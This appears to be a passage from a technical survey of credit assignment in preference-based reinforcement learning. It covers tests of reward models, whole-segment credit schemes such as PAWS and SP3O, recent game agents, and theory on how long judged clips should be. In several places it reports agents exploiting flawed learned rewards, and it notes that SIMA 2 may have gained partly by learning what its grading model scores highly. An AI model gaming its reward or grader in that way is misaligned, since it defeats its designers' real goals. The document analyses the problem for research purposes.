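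The tests covered the tomato grid world (100 steps per episode), motorway merging (300), pandemic lockdown policy (192) and insulin dosing (5,760, cut into three parts for judging). Simulated judges gave between 361 and 6,241 noisy labels per round, based on the true return. After two updates, the repaired reward produced better policies than every rival method in three of the tasks, and in the motorway task it matched learning a reward from scratch. The method still needs a written reward with some relation to the goal. When the researchers started from a randomly initialised network in the tomato world, the method did not reach near-optimal play.

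Performance was noisy, and in several tasks the rival methods' performance rose and fell as more comparisons were added. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hypothesise that credit assignment over full trajectories caused the noise, and that shorter segments would avoid it. They used full trajectories anyway, because labels based on the summed reward of short segments match human judgments poorly. The looping tomato agent makes the hypothesis plausible, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also observe that small changes in a reward can cause large changes in a policy's performance, which would produce noise even if credit were assigned almost correctly. Varying only the segment length would test the hypothesis directly.

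### Four tests of a reward model

The most common test is the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly. A model can score well on this test and still assign credit badly. All three sets of rewards for the clip with the door switch would pass, because only their totals count. The pairs are also often easy. A crude cue is enough to tell an expert from a policy that acts mostly at random, but training may lead the agent to cases where the cue fails. Tien and colleagues found that some models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent. The test is more useful if it includes pairs from the newly trained agent.

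When a simulator supplies the true reward, researchers can correlate it with the learned reward step by step. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the two against each other, summed over intervals of 25 and 1,000 steps. In *Q\*bert*, the reward model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over 25 steps but closely matched the game score over 1,000 steps. They warn that loose alignment over short intervals can let an agent exploit badly timed rewards.

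Correlation can be low when nothing is wrong, because potential shaping changes the step rewards without changing the best policy. It can also be high despite a real fault, because the free constant does not affect it. The result depends heavily on which steps are included. In recordings where the agent enters each tomato square once, a reward for every entry correlates perfectly with a reward for first visits. Tien and colleagues had this problem with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and scale. Models trained on noisy labels were closer to the true reward than models trained on clean ones when measured on the training recordings, but further from it when measured on the states that the trained agents visited.

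An edited trajectory tests one suspected cause at a time. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) compares the average reward that the model gives part of a trajectory with the average it gives an altered version that could really happen. In a game, a tester can save the state just before the agent presses the switch, make it stop short, and let the game continue. If the model credits the press, the reward drops at that step. If it credits standing by the wall, the reward barely changes, although the door stays shut. The colour swap in Hwang and colleagues' experiment applies the same method to a whole test set.

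This method finds only the faults that the tester thought to look for. Letting the game continue after the edit changes everything that follows, so the tester has to compare the rewards step by step, not just the totals. Pasting in a single altered frame avoids that, but it creates a sequence that the game could never produce, so the model's output may reflect only how unfamiliar the input is.

The most demanding test is to freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. When Ibarz and colleagues did this with reward models from successful runs, the new agents scored far worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* than agents that had learned alongside the reward model. Predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply. During joint training, judges could penalize each exploit as it appeared.

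McKinney and colleagues repeated the test with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using scripted labels and 50 new agents per setting. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original agent better and the new agents worse. They hypothesize that a skilled agent's clips show mostly good running, so the reward model learns little about how a beginner should progress to that level.

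A model can fail this test because it scores steps from its training data wrongly or because it generalizes badly to new steps, and the result doesn't show which. It may also pass only because training stopped early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repaired rewards trained new policies well in the traffic, lockdown and insulin tasks, but performance in the insulin task declined when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

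### Telling bad credit from other faults

An agent that stands still on a ladder may have a bad reward, or it may never have found the key. The easiest check is to use the learned reward to score both the agent's own episodes and a few episodes of known good play, such as human demonstrations.

| Suspected fault | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Score good play and the agent's play with the learned reward | The agent's bad play scores higher |
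| Poor exploration | Start the agent partway through good episodes, or give it demonstrations | The agent now succeeds |
| Optimiser failure | Train with the same algorithm on the true reward | The agent still fails, even with help exploring |
| Noisy labels | Refit the reward model on error-free labels for the same pairs | The behaviour improves |

Tien and colleagues ran the first check in Reacher, where the spinning policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. The optimiser had found a policy that scored well under the learned reward, so the fault was in the reward. For Ibarz and colleagues, the obstacle was exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where agents made no progress from preferences alone and needed human demonstrations.

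Label noise is harder to distinguish from misplaced credit, because it is a fault in its own right and also makes credit assignment worse. The human judges in the Atari experiments mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs. Scripted errors at that rate made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the robot tasks, noisy labels led to much worse policies while test accuracy stayed high, so test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either.

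If the reward is still wrong with clean labels, the next check is whether the compared clips contain the overvalued step. If they do, the model has divided the credit badly. Otherwise, the comparisons never covered that step, and the natural remedy is to compare new clips from the current agent.

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when the reward is correct. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always to the right, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites agents that learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The confusion is in the policy, so better comparisons would not fix it, but moving the coin during training might.

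## Giving every step in a judged stretch the same credit

A reward model trained on comparisons learns how good whole clips are, and many of the failures described above begin when a training algorithm uses it to score single steps. The simplest remedy is to give the whole judged stretch one score and apply it to every action in the stretch. In the clip with the door switch, the walk, the press and the wait would all become more likely, each with the same weight. This credits some actions that achieved nothing, but it doesn't rely on a division of credit among steps that the comparisons don't determine.

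A reward of 0.4 per step encouraged the agent to linger by the door, because each extra step added to its total. When the whole stretch gets a single score, waiting does not increase the agent's reward unless the judge prefers longer clips.

### One score for a ten-second run

Jelley and colleagues trained their *Bleeding Edge* agent this way. A match begins on a small island, where players run to one of three jumppads that launch them towards different parts of the main map. A direct run takes about ten seconds, or about 100 steps at the agent's 10 decisions a second. An agent that presses buttons at random never reaches any of the jumppads. The researchers wanted to train an agent that always takes one chosen jumppad.

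The agent sees only the screen and controls 12 buttons and two joysticks. It first learned by behavioural cloning from 9,875 hours of human play, with the latest 32 frames as context. After this training, it reached a jumppad in 56 per cent of 1,000 test episodes. Further cloning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each jumppad, raised that to 89 per cent. At this point the agent had no preference between the jumppads.

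To supply the preferences, Jelley and colleagues recorded 1,000 of the agent's runs for training a reward model and 1,400 for testing it. A script ranked the runs, without human comparisons. Runs that reached the chosen jumppad came first, then those that reached another jumppad, then those that reached none, and within each group faster runs ranked higher. The 1,000 training runs give almost 500,000 pairs, but about 15 runs are enough for 100 comparisons.

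The reward model passes a run through the cloned agent's network, reduces each of the 100 steps to three numbers, and feeds all 300 numbers into a second network that outputs one score. The score is not a sum over steps, so the model has no step rewards that could be misread. It ranked about 90 per cent of test pairs correctly after 100 comparisons and all of them by 500,000.

A reward model that scores whole runs can still learn a coincidental pattern. In a second version of their reward model, Jelley and colleagues replaced the agent's network with a random transformation of the images. When the right jumppad was the goal, this version's accuracy fell to about 20 per cent as the number of comparisons grew. They suspect that it learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, since 84 per cent of the successful runs to the right jumppad began there.

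For the last stage they used REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent plays an episode $\tau$, the reward model scores it, and training minimises

$$\mathcal L = -\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(\tau)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t,\dots)\Big]$$

The score $\hat r(\tau)$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies the log-probability of every action in the run. Each action in a run that scores 0.9 therefore gets nine times the weight of an action in a run that scores 0.1. There is no discounting, so the first step gets as much credit as the last. Jelley and colleagues took this approach from research on language models, where reinforcing the whole response had worked as well as more elaborate methods.

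Training ran for 9,600 episodes in batches of 16, about a day of real-time play, and changed only the last layers of the network. When the goal was the left jumppad, the agent learned to reach it consistently with every reward model, including the one trained on 100 comparisons, but this took most of the 600 updates. More accurate reward models generally gave better results. An extra round of cloning before this training, on the 20% of recorded runs that the reward model scored highest, made learning faster in every case.

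### Why the right jumppad took longer

Without the extra cloning, the agent reached the right jumppad in only about 40 per cent of episodes after the same day of training, even though the task looks like a mirror image of reaching the left one.

Jelley and colleagues traced the difference to starting positions. Two of the four starting points are on the right-hand side of the island, so about half the episodes begin there. But only 1 per cent of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right jumppad had started on that side, so in half its episodes the agent almost never produced a run that REINFORCE could reward. Runs to the left jumppad had started fairly evenly from all four points.

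They checked this by training the earlier agent, which hadn't been trained on the 300 curated runs and behaved in more varied ways. It learned to go left and right more symmetrically, but it learned more slowly and had a lower final success rate. So the curated runs had made the agent better at reaching jumppads but had also narrowed the routes it tried. The extra round of cloning corrected the imbalance, and the agent then learned to go right within the original budget.

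This is mainly a failure of exploration, and no way of dividing credit can reward a run the agent never makes. But the scoring may have made it worse. From the right-hand starting points, the agent usually reached one of the other jumppads at best, which the script ranks above reaching none. The loss subtracts nothing from the score, so training makes the actions in even a mediocre run more likely. Subtracting the average score for the same starting point would have removed most of this effect.

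### Why noise grows with the number of steps

REINFORCE estimates which way to change the policy from a handful of episodes. With one score for the whole episode, the estimate gets noisier as episodes get longer. To see why, write $\psi_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ that makes action $a_t$ more likely. One episode with return $R$ gives the estimate

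$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \psi_t$$

Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so the pushes average out to zero over the actions the policy might take:

$$\mathbb E[\psi_t \mid s_t] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Pushes from different steps are therefore uncorrelated, so the mean squared length of their sum is the sum of their mean squared lengths. If each step contributes $v$ on average, the total over $T$ steps is $Tv$. If the actions have no effect and every episode returns the same $R$, the true gradient is zero, but the estimate from one episode has a mean squared length of $R^2Tv$, which is all noise and grows in proportion to the number of steps.

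A small example shows how this compares with the signal. An agent presses button A or B at each of $T$ steps, with equal probability, and a single parameter sets its preference for A at every step. Then $\psi_t$ is $+\tfrac12$ for A and $-\tfrac12$ for B. The return is 1 if the agent pressed A at one decisive step and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is $\tfrac14$ however long the episode is, because only one step matters. The variance of the estimate is

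$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{T}{8} - \frac{1}{16} = \frac{2T-1}{16}$$

Averaging over $n$ episodes divides the variance by $n$. The agent needs $2T-1$ episodes to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. That is 1 episode for one step, 199 for 100 steps and 5,999 for 3,000 steps, as in a five-minute task.

Subtracting the average return of $\tfrac12$ from every score cuts the requirement to $T-1$ episodes, which still grows with $T$. A perfect advantage estimate would remove the noise entirely in this example, since it is $\pm\tfrac12$ at the decisive step and 0 everywhere else. But such an estimate usually comes from a second network (a critic) that learns to predict returns, and learning this from final scores is itself a credit assignment problem.

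The *Bleeding Edge* agent had an easier problem than the button-presser. Dozens of its steps affect which jumppad it reaches, so the signal is larger. Cloning had also trained it to choose routine actions with high probability, so those actions add little noise. If the policy chooses A with probability 0.99, the mean square of $\psi_t$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. One score per run is therefore workable for a ten-second task that starts from a competent clone, but the experiment gives much less reason to expect it to work for a five-minute task.

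### Segment weights for recorded data

Robots often have to learn from recordings alone, without collecting new episodes. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, ICML 2026), short for Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments, applies shared credit to this setting with a three-stage method.

First, a network $A_\phi$ learns to assign an advantage to each step. It is trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on segment sums, but with advantages in place of rewards, because judges are assumed to respond to how good the actions are. As with rewards, the loss constrains only the segment totals.

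Second, each recorded segment receives a weight that depends on its total:

$$w(\tau) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{A_\phi(\tau)}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad A_\phi(\tau) = \sum_t A_\phi(s_t, a_t)$$

The exponential comes from maximising the average advantage of a new distribution of segments while limiting its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the recorded distribution. The solution is the recorded distribution with each segment's probability multiplied by $w(\tau)$. The limit matters because the advantage network is unreliable for behaviour unlike the recordings.

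Third, the policy imitates the recordings with these weights:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau} w(\tau) \sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in\tau} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This looks much like the REINFORCE objective, since one number again multiplies the log-probability of every action in the stretch. But the stretches are fixed recordings, so the algorithm can go over them until it converges instead of needing new play for each noisy estimate.

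In the door clip, sharing one weight keeps the step weights from depending on how the network happened to divide the return. All three divisions total 2, so with $\lambda = 1$ every step gets a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If each step had its own weight, the division that penalizes the approach would give the press a weight of 55 and each step towards the switch a weight of 0.37. The agent would then learn a lot about pressing switches but little about walking to them.

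The parameter $\lambda$ sets how selective the imitation is. Taranovic and colleagues choose it through the effective sample size, a standard measure of how many examples a weighted dataset is really using:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If four segments have total advantages of 3, 2, 1 and 0, then $\lambda = 10$ gives them nearly equal weights and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.95, which is close to ordinary cloning. With $\lambda = 1$ it is 2.1, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ it is 1.07, so the policy copies almost only the best segment. The user sets a target for $n_{\text{eff}}$, such as 10 per cent of the data, and the algorithm searches for the $\lambda$ that meets it. In tests on three robot tasks, 10 per cent worked best with 500 comparisons, but the best share was considerably larger with 50 comparisons because a tenth of a small dataset is too little to learn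 a policy from.

### Segment weights against single-step weights

The main tests used ten Meta-World tasks. The recordings came in equal parts from four versions of a robot policy saved at different points in training, so the behaviour ranged from poor to expert. To label the segments, a script summed the log-probabilities that the best version assigned to each segment's recorded actions and marked the one with the higher total as preferred. Most segments ran for 64 steps.

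Taranovic and colleagues then trained policies with the same kinds of advantage network, but weighted each action by the exponential of its own predicted advantage instead of its segment's total. They tried two network designs, a simple MLP that processes one step at a time and a transformer that processes the whole segment.

| Average success over ten tasks | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
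| Segment weights, MLP | 51% | 78% |
| Segment weights, transformer | 52% | 78% |
| Single-step weights, MLP | 40% | 67% |
| Single-step weights, transformer | 44% | 63% |
| Plain cloning, no preferences | 46% | 57% |

The choice of network hardly mattered with segment weights. With 50 comparisons, single-step weights did worse than ignoring the preferences, which suggests that the learned division of credit was mostly noise. The pattern held in nearly every task. The main exception was Lever Pull, where the two kinds of weight performed about equally.

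The evaluation reports the peak of each smoothed training curve, which somewhat inflates all these figures, but it does so for every method. The strongest competing method, a transformer reward model combined with standard offline reinforcement learning, reached 73.5 per cent with 500 comparisons. On each of four locomotion tasks, one of the two segment-weighted versions had the highest return with 500 comparisons. The results were less consistent with 50 comparisons, and on HalfCheetah the MLP version scored 810, compared with 1,019 for plain cloning.

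Two further tests varied the segment length. In the first, Taranovic and colleagues trained everything on segments of a given length, from a single step up to 64. They added comparisons for the shorter segments so that the advantage network saw about the same number of steps each time. At a length of one, the two methods are identical. As segments grew, single-step weighting got sharply worse, with most of the drop by about 16 steps, while segment weighting stayed much more stable. Sixteen steps is barely longer than the shortest clips in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments. If the result carries over, most clips that a person could judge are long enough to make single-step values unreliable.

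The second test is the more telling one because it leaves the advantage network alone. The network learned from 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and only the length of the stretch that shared a weight changed:

| Steps sharing one weight | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 78.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% | 64.3% |

The comparisons determine the total over 64 steps, but they give little more information about how that total is divided among eight blocks of eight steps than about how it is divided among single steps. With eight-step blocks, the success rate is already close to the 63 per cent that the transformer reached with single-step weights.

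### Do the trained policies rank actions better?

Success rates show only indirectly whether a policy has learned which actions were good. To measure this more directly, Taranovic and colleagues took 1,000 segments per task and ranked the actions in each segment twice, once by how likely the expert policy was to take them and once by how likely the trained policy was. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

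The average was 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with single-step weights. Segment weighting gives every action in a segment the same weight, but an action that appears mostly in good segments still ends up with more weight overall. Links between clips help a reward model find the decisive step in the same way.

An average correlation of 0.22 is still weak. Results also varied widely by task, from 0.57 for closing a faucet to −0.26 for Lever Pull, where segment weights did worse on this measure than single-step weights. Shared credit produced better policies here, even though it recovered little of the expert's ordering of individual actions.

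### Human labels

Taranovic and colleagues also asked ten people from outside their team to compare 50 pairs of videos for each of two tasks. Each training run used one person's labels, so the results include differences between judges.

In the door-opening task, the two segment-weighted versions succeeded 86 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the best rival and 74 per cent for plain cloning. In the button-pressing task, they succeeded 56 and 57 per cent of the time, compared with 55 and 45 per cent. The lead over the best rival is not convincing on either task. Even in the door task, where the gap is larger, the MLP version's advantage over that rival was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, although its advantage over the other five methods was. The test with human labels left out the single-step version of the method,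 so the evidence that segment weights beat single-step weights comes entirely from scripted labels.

### When a segment mixes good and bad actions

Shared credit works best if the actions in a segment are of similar quality. Suppose a robot carries a peg well for 60 steps, then drops it in the last four. If the segment loses its comparisons, the 60 good actions get a low weight. If it wins because the other segments were even worse, the robot also learns to copy the drop.

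Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings in the PAWS experiments largely satisfied this condition by design, because each came from one policy of roughly constant skill. They argue that such data resemble recordings from several human operators of different ability, and are more realistic than data made by the more common practice of adding independent random noise to an expert's actions. They expect single-step weights to do better with that kind of noise.

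Giving every step in a segment the same credit probably works for operators, who tend to be skilled or clumsy for minutes at a time. Whether it works for games is less clear, because a good player can lose a fight through one late dodge, and the steps a designer most wants to identify may be the ones that differ from everything around them. An experiment that gradually mixed good and bad actions within segments would show at what point equal credit stops being the better choice.

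### Whole-episode scores in recent game agents

Much of the recent progress in general-purpose game agents comes from imitation, which avoids the question of how to assign credit. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained an agent by behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, without any scores. Teams that do go on to reinforcement learning differ in what they score.

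*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays commercial 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. After learning from human play, the agent trains on tasks that a program can check, such as gathering a resource, and receives a reward for success. Some tasks add shaped rewards for partial progress or for following instructions closely, so even this stage does not depend only on the final outcome.

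A later stage does use whole-episode scores. In a game the agent has never trained on, one Gemini model proposes tasks and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. Human preferences affect the scores only indirectly, through the rubric, which the SIMA Team adjusted until its scores agreed with a small set of human comparisons. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The description of this stage gives no rule for dividing a score among the actions.

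In the Viking survival game *ASKA*, the agent initially passed the threshold on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after several rounds it passed on all of them. The same Gemini model supplied the training scores and graded this result, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. Some independent support comes from a separate run in which a person gave the instructions. In that run, a self-trained agent got much further through the game than the original had and built a shelter within an hour.

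Google DeepMind's website still presented SIMA 2 as its SIMA agent in November 2026. The company's most striking game result since then used a different approach. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four general-purpose coding agents defeated the game's final boss in 27 hours, after 605 deaths. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, so each decision covered a long stretch of play and nobody had to assign credit to single keystrokes.

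Other recent agents get credit step by step. For *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 16 small games that report the score after every action. The reward for a step is the change in score, and an action gets credit only for rewards that come after it. If the agent hits targets at steps 10 and 40, an action at step 20 gets credit for the second hit but not the first. Subtracting a critic's estimate of the return removes more of the noise that a single episode score would leave in. This training raised the smaller of two models from 10.5 to 38.3 per cent success on 300 tasks in Minecraft, which was not among the training games. *Apprentice* (2026) also judges single steps, using hand-written expert programs.

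Ouyang, Wang and colleagues could easily assign credit to each step because they wrote the games and could read the score at any moment. Their episodes also lasted at most 50 steps. The SIMA Team turned to whole-episode ratings in games where it had only the video and a written instruction, which is also all that a person comparing two clips has.

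## How long the judged segment should be

Short segments narrow down which actions deserve credit, and a judge can get through more of them, but they show less of what the actions led to. If a clip ends as the agent presses a switch, the judge has to guess whether a door will open. Showing the whole episode removes this guesswork, but then one verdict covers hundreds of steps.

One recent theory of how to balance these pressures favours cutting an episode into many short segments, while another favours an intermediate length, largely because their assumptions about the judge differ.

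### Thumbs up or thumbs down

The case for short segments comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), which divides an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ segments of equal length and has a judge give feedback on each one. Every step has an unknown reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. With binary feedback, the judge gives a thumbs-up with probability equal to the sigmoid of the segment's total reward, and a thumbs-down otherwise. With sum feedback, the judge reports the total plus a random error from each step.

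Their algorithm for binary feedback resembles Dueling Posterior Sampling. It fits rewards to all the verdicts so far, adds random noise where the rewards are still uncertain, and plays the best policy for the result. The bound on its regret, the total reward it loses while learning, contains the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\Big)$$

If an episode can earn at most 10 points ($H r_{\max} = 10$), the factor falls quickly as the number of segments rises:

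| Segments per episode ($m$) | Most that one segment can earn | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 148 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.65 |

Shorter segments can make similar policies easier to tell apart because the sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Suppose one policy earns 10 points per episode and a slightly worse one earns 9, spread evenly over the steps. When the judge rates whole episodes, the better policy gets a thumbs-down about once in 22,000 episodes and the worse one about once in 8,100. The gap between these rates would reach two standard errors after about 111,000 episodes of each policy. With ten segments per episode, the better policy earns 1 point per segment and gets a thumbs-down on 27 per cent of them, while the worse one earns 0.9 and gets a thumbs-down on 29 per cent. The gap then reaches two standard errors after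 about 400 episodes, or 4,000 verdicts, for each policy.

Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor almost as large as this one. Their proof uses an environment where the first action leads either to a state with reward $r_{\max}$ at every step or to one with slightly less. The lower bound also contains a factor of $\sqrt m$, so it gives little reason to divide the trajectory further once the maximum total reward in a segment is about 1. In a simulation with nine states, five actions and 100-step episodes, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased.

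With sum feedback, the number of segments makes almost no difference. Regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps grows in proportion to $\sqrt{HK}$, and a matching lower bound shows that using more segments can't improve this rate. Each step adds its own error, so the sum of ten segment scores is exactly as noisy as a single score for the whole episode, and the agent only needs to know which policy has the best total. If a person misjudged every segment by about the same amount, whatever its length, longer segments would be better.

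The theorem about binary feedback applies to judgments of single segments and does not carry over directly to pairs. When a judge compares two clips, the sigmoid acts on the difference between their total points. The policies that earn 10 and 9 points differ by 1, so a judge who compares whole episodes prefers the better one 73 per cent of the time, and about 15 comparisons can tell them apart. Segments a tenth as long differ by only 0.1, so telling the policies apart would take about 1,600 comparisons. For two policies of similar quality, the same kind of judge therefore gives more information per comparison on long clips.

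The flat ends of the preference curve matter when the two clips in a pair have very different total scores. If an expert earns 0.1 points more per step than a beginner, their 10-step clips differ by 1 point and their 100-step clips by 10. At a 10-point difference, the judge prefers the expert virtually every time, so the labels no longer show how much better the expert is.

### Unequal segments

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues extended these results to environments with too many states to list. They do this by assuming that each step's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so the agent learns $d$ weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action. The exponential factor remains, and it is now exactly the same in the upper and lower bounds. With sum feedback, the number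 of segments still hardly matters.

They also allow the algorithm to watch an episode first and then choose where to cut it. In their regret bound, a segment of $\ell$ steps contributes

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$$

This grows so fast with length that one long segment can dominate the sum. In the 10-point episode, the sum is 301 for two equal halves and about 8,110 for a nine-to-one split. The regret bound depends on the square root of the sum, so the uneven split makes this part of the bound about five times larger. For a given number of segments, equal lengths minimize the sum. Equal lengths also gave the lowest regret in simulations with 24-step episodes cut into four or six segments.

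The result favoring equal cuts comes from comparing upper bounds under a standard analysis, so it doesn't prove that equal cuts are always best. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from choosing cuts based on what happens in the episode. Their judge also evaluates every segment equally well, even one that starts halfway through a grasp.

### SP3O and the judge's guess about the future

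The argument for an intermediate length comes from Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*. The name stands for Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization, a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons of segments, without a reward model. It assumes that the judge considers what will probably happen after the clip as well as what happens in it. The judge's score for a segment of $L$ steps is

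$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

and the probability of preferring one segment is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. Here $\hat Q$ is the judge's estimate of the return from the last step onwards if the agent carries on with its present policy. The estimate can be wrong by up to $\nu$. If two clips show a robot at the same average distance from its goal, this judge prefers the one in which the robot is approaching. The judge needs to understand only the policy on screen, whereas the regret model requires some knowledge of optimal play.

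Each round of training starts with the current policy playing a batch of episodes. The algorithm keeps a frozen copy of that policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, cuts the episodes into segments of $L$ steps, and pairs the segments. It asks for several verdicts on each pair and converts the share $\hat p$ that favours the first segment into an estimated difference in score:

$$D = \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

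If 44 of 50 verdicts favour the first segment, $D$ is about 2. The policy $\pi_\theta$ then trains on $N_p$ such pairs to minimise a loss that, apart from a safeguard, is

$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{n=1}^{N_p} D_n \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_{n,k}\mid s^1_{n,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_{n,k}\mid s^1_{n,k})}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_{n,k}\mid s^2_{n,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_{n,k}\mid s^2_{n,k})}$$

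where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy from the previous update. The ratios correct for the fact that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produced the segments, and the safeguard stops ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 from driving large updates. Only $\pi_\theta$ changes, so a positive $D$ makes the actions in the first segment more likely and a negative $D$ makes them less likely. The algorithm also uses each pair in reverse, with the sign of $D$ flipped, to learn from the second segment.

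At the first update every ratio equals 1, and the gradient for a pair is $D$ times the sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the first segment's steps. This is the REINFORCE update with a segment in place of an episode, so every step in the segment gets the same credit. Assmus and colleagues prove that the expected update points in the same direction as one based on whole episodes if the judge estimates the future correctly and the segments come from the current policy.

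The choice of $L$ affects how accurately the segments measure the policy's value. If the judge watches $N$ steps per update, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,N}} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The square-root term grows with $L$, because longer segments mean fewer of them in the same viewing time. The term with $\nu$ shrinks, because the judge's guess applies to a more distant and more heavily discounted future. Take $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, so that a return is at most 100. Let the judge's guess be wrong by up to 20, with 90,000 steps to watch and $\delta = 0.05$:

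| Segment length | Error from having few segments | Error from the judge's guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 200 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| 500 | 14.3 | 0.1 | 14.4 |

With a sixteenth of the viewing time, the error from having few segments is four times larger, and single-step segments give the lowest total error. The bound covers only the estimate of the policy's value. The policy update has another source of noise, which grows with the number of steps that share a score.

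### How SP3O performed

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps on three simulated MuJoCo robots (Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). They compared it with three methods that judge whole episodes (Online DPO, P3O and ZPG) and varied the episode length. As episodes got longer, SP3O's average reward per step rose for Ant and Swimmer and stayed level for HalfCheetah. Online DPO also improved for Ant, and P3O stayed level for Ant and HalfCheetah, but in every other case the whole-episode methods got worse. With the longest episodes, SP3O outperformed all three methods on each robot with at least one of its segment lengths.

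The comparison with Online DPO and P3O used the same number of judged steps for each method, which allowed SP3O many more pairs. When episodes last 1,000 steps, 45 pairs of whole episodes contain as many steps as 900 pairs of 50-step segments. The judge was a script that gave 50 noisy verdicts on each pair, so 900 pairs per update over 100 updates required 4.5 million verdicts. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, people would need roughly 3,750 to 6,250 hours to give as many verdicts. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain.

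The script also had an advantage over any human viewer because, for the future value $\hat Q$, it used the rewards that the agent collected after the clip ended. A person would have to guess these from the clip, so the tests don't show how well SP3O would work with a judge who is systematically wrong about what a behaviour will lead to.

A further HalfCheetah test varied the segment length from 5 to 40 steps and the viewing budget from one-sixteenth to twice the original, with 4,000 random seeds. The best segment length rose steadily with the budget, as the error bound predicts.

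The language-model test trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while P3O and Online DPO compared whole continuations, and an automatic toxicity score decided each pair. With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did about as well as P3O and better than Online DPO. When the limit rose to 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps and the other two slowed down. This task favours short segments because a reader can usually tell that a sentence is toxic without knowing what follows.

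### Why the two theories differ

In Du and colleagues' theory, the judge responds only to the rewards inside a segment, so a clip that ends early leaves out nothing the judge needs. In the SP3O model, the judge guesses what comes next, and relies mostly on that guess when the clip is very short. If the guess is always right ($\nu = 0$), the SP3O error bound is also lowest for single steps, and the two theories no longer disagree about short segments.

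The theories also differ on long segments. A judge who adds up rewards becomes more certain as clips get longer, which pushes the verdicts towards the flat ends of the sigmoid. In the SP3O experiments, the script divided the difference between two whole episodes by their length, so it effectively compared average rewards and its certainty did not grow with length. Long segments take more of the judge's time there, so the judge gets through fewer of them. People probably fall somewhere in between, since someone who watches a five-minute match instead of a five-second clip is unlikely to become sixty times more certain.

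### Experiments on clip length

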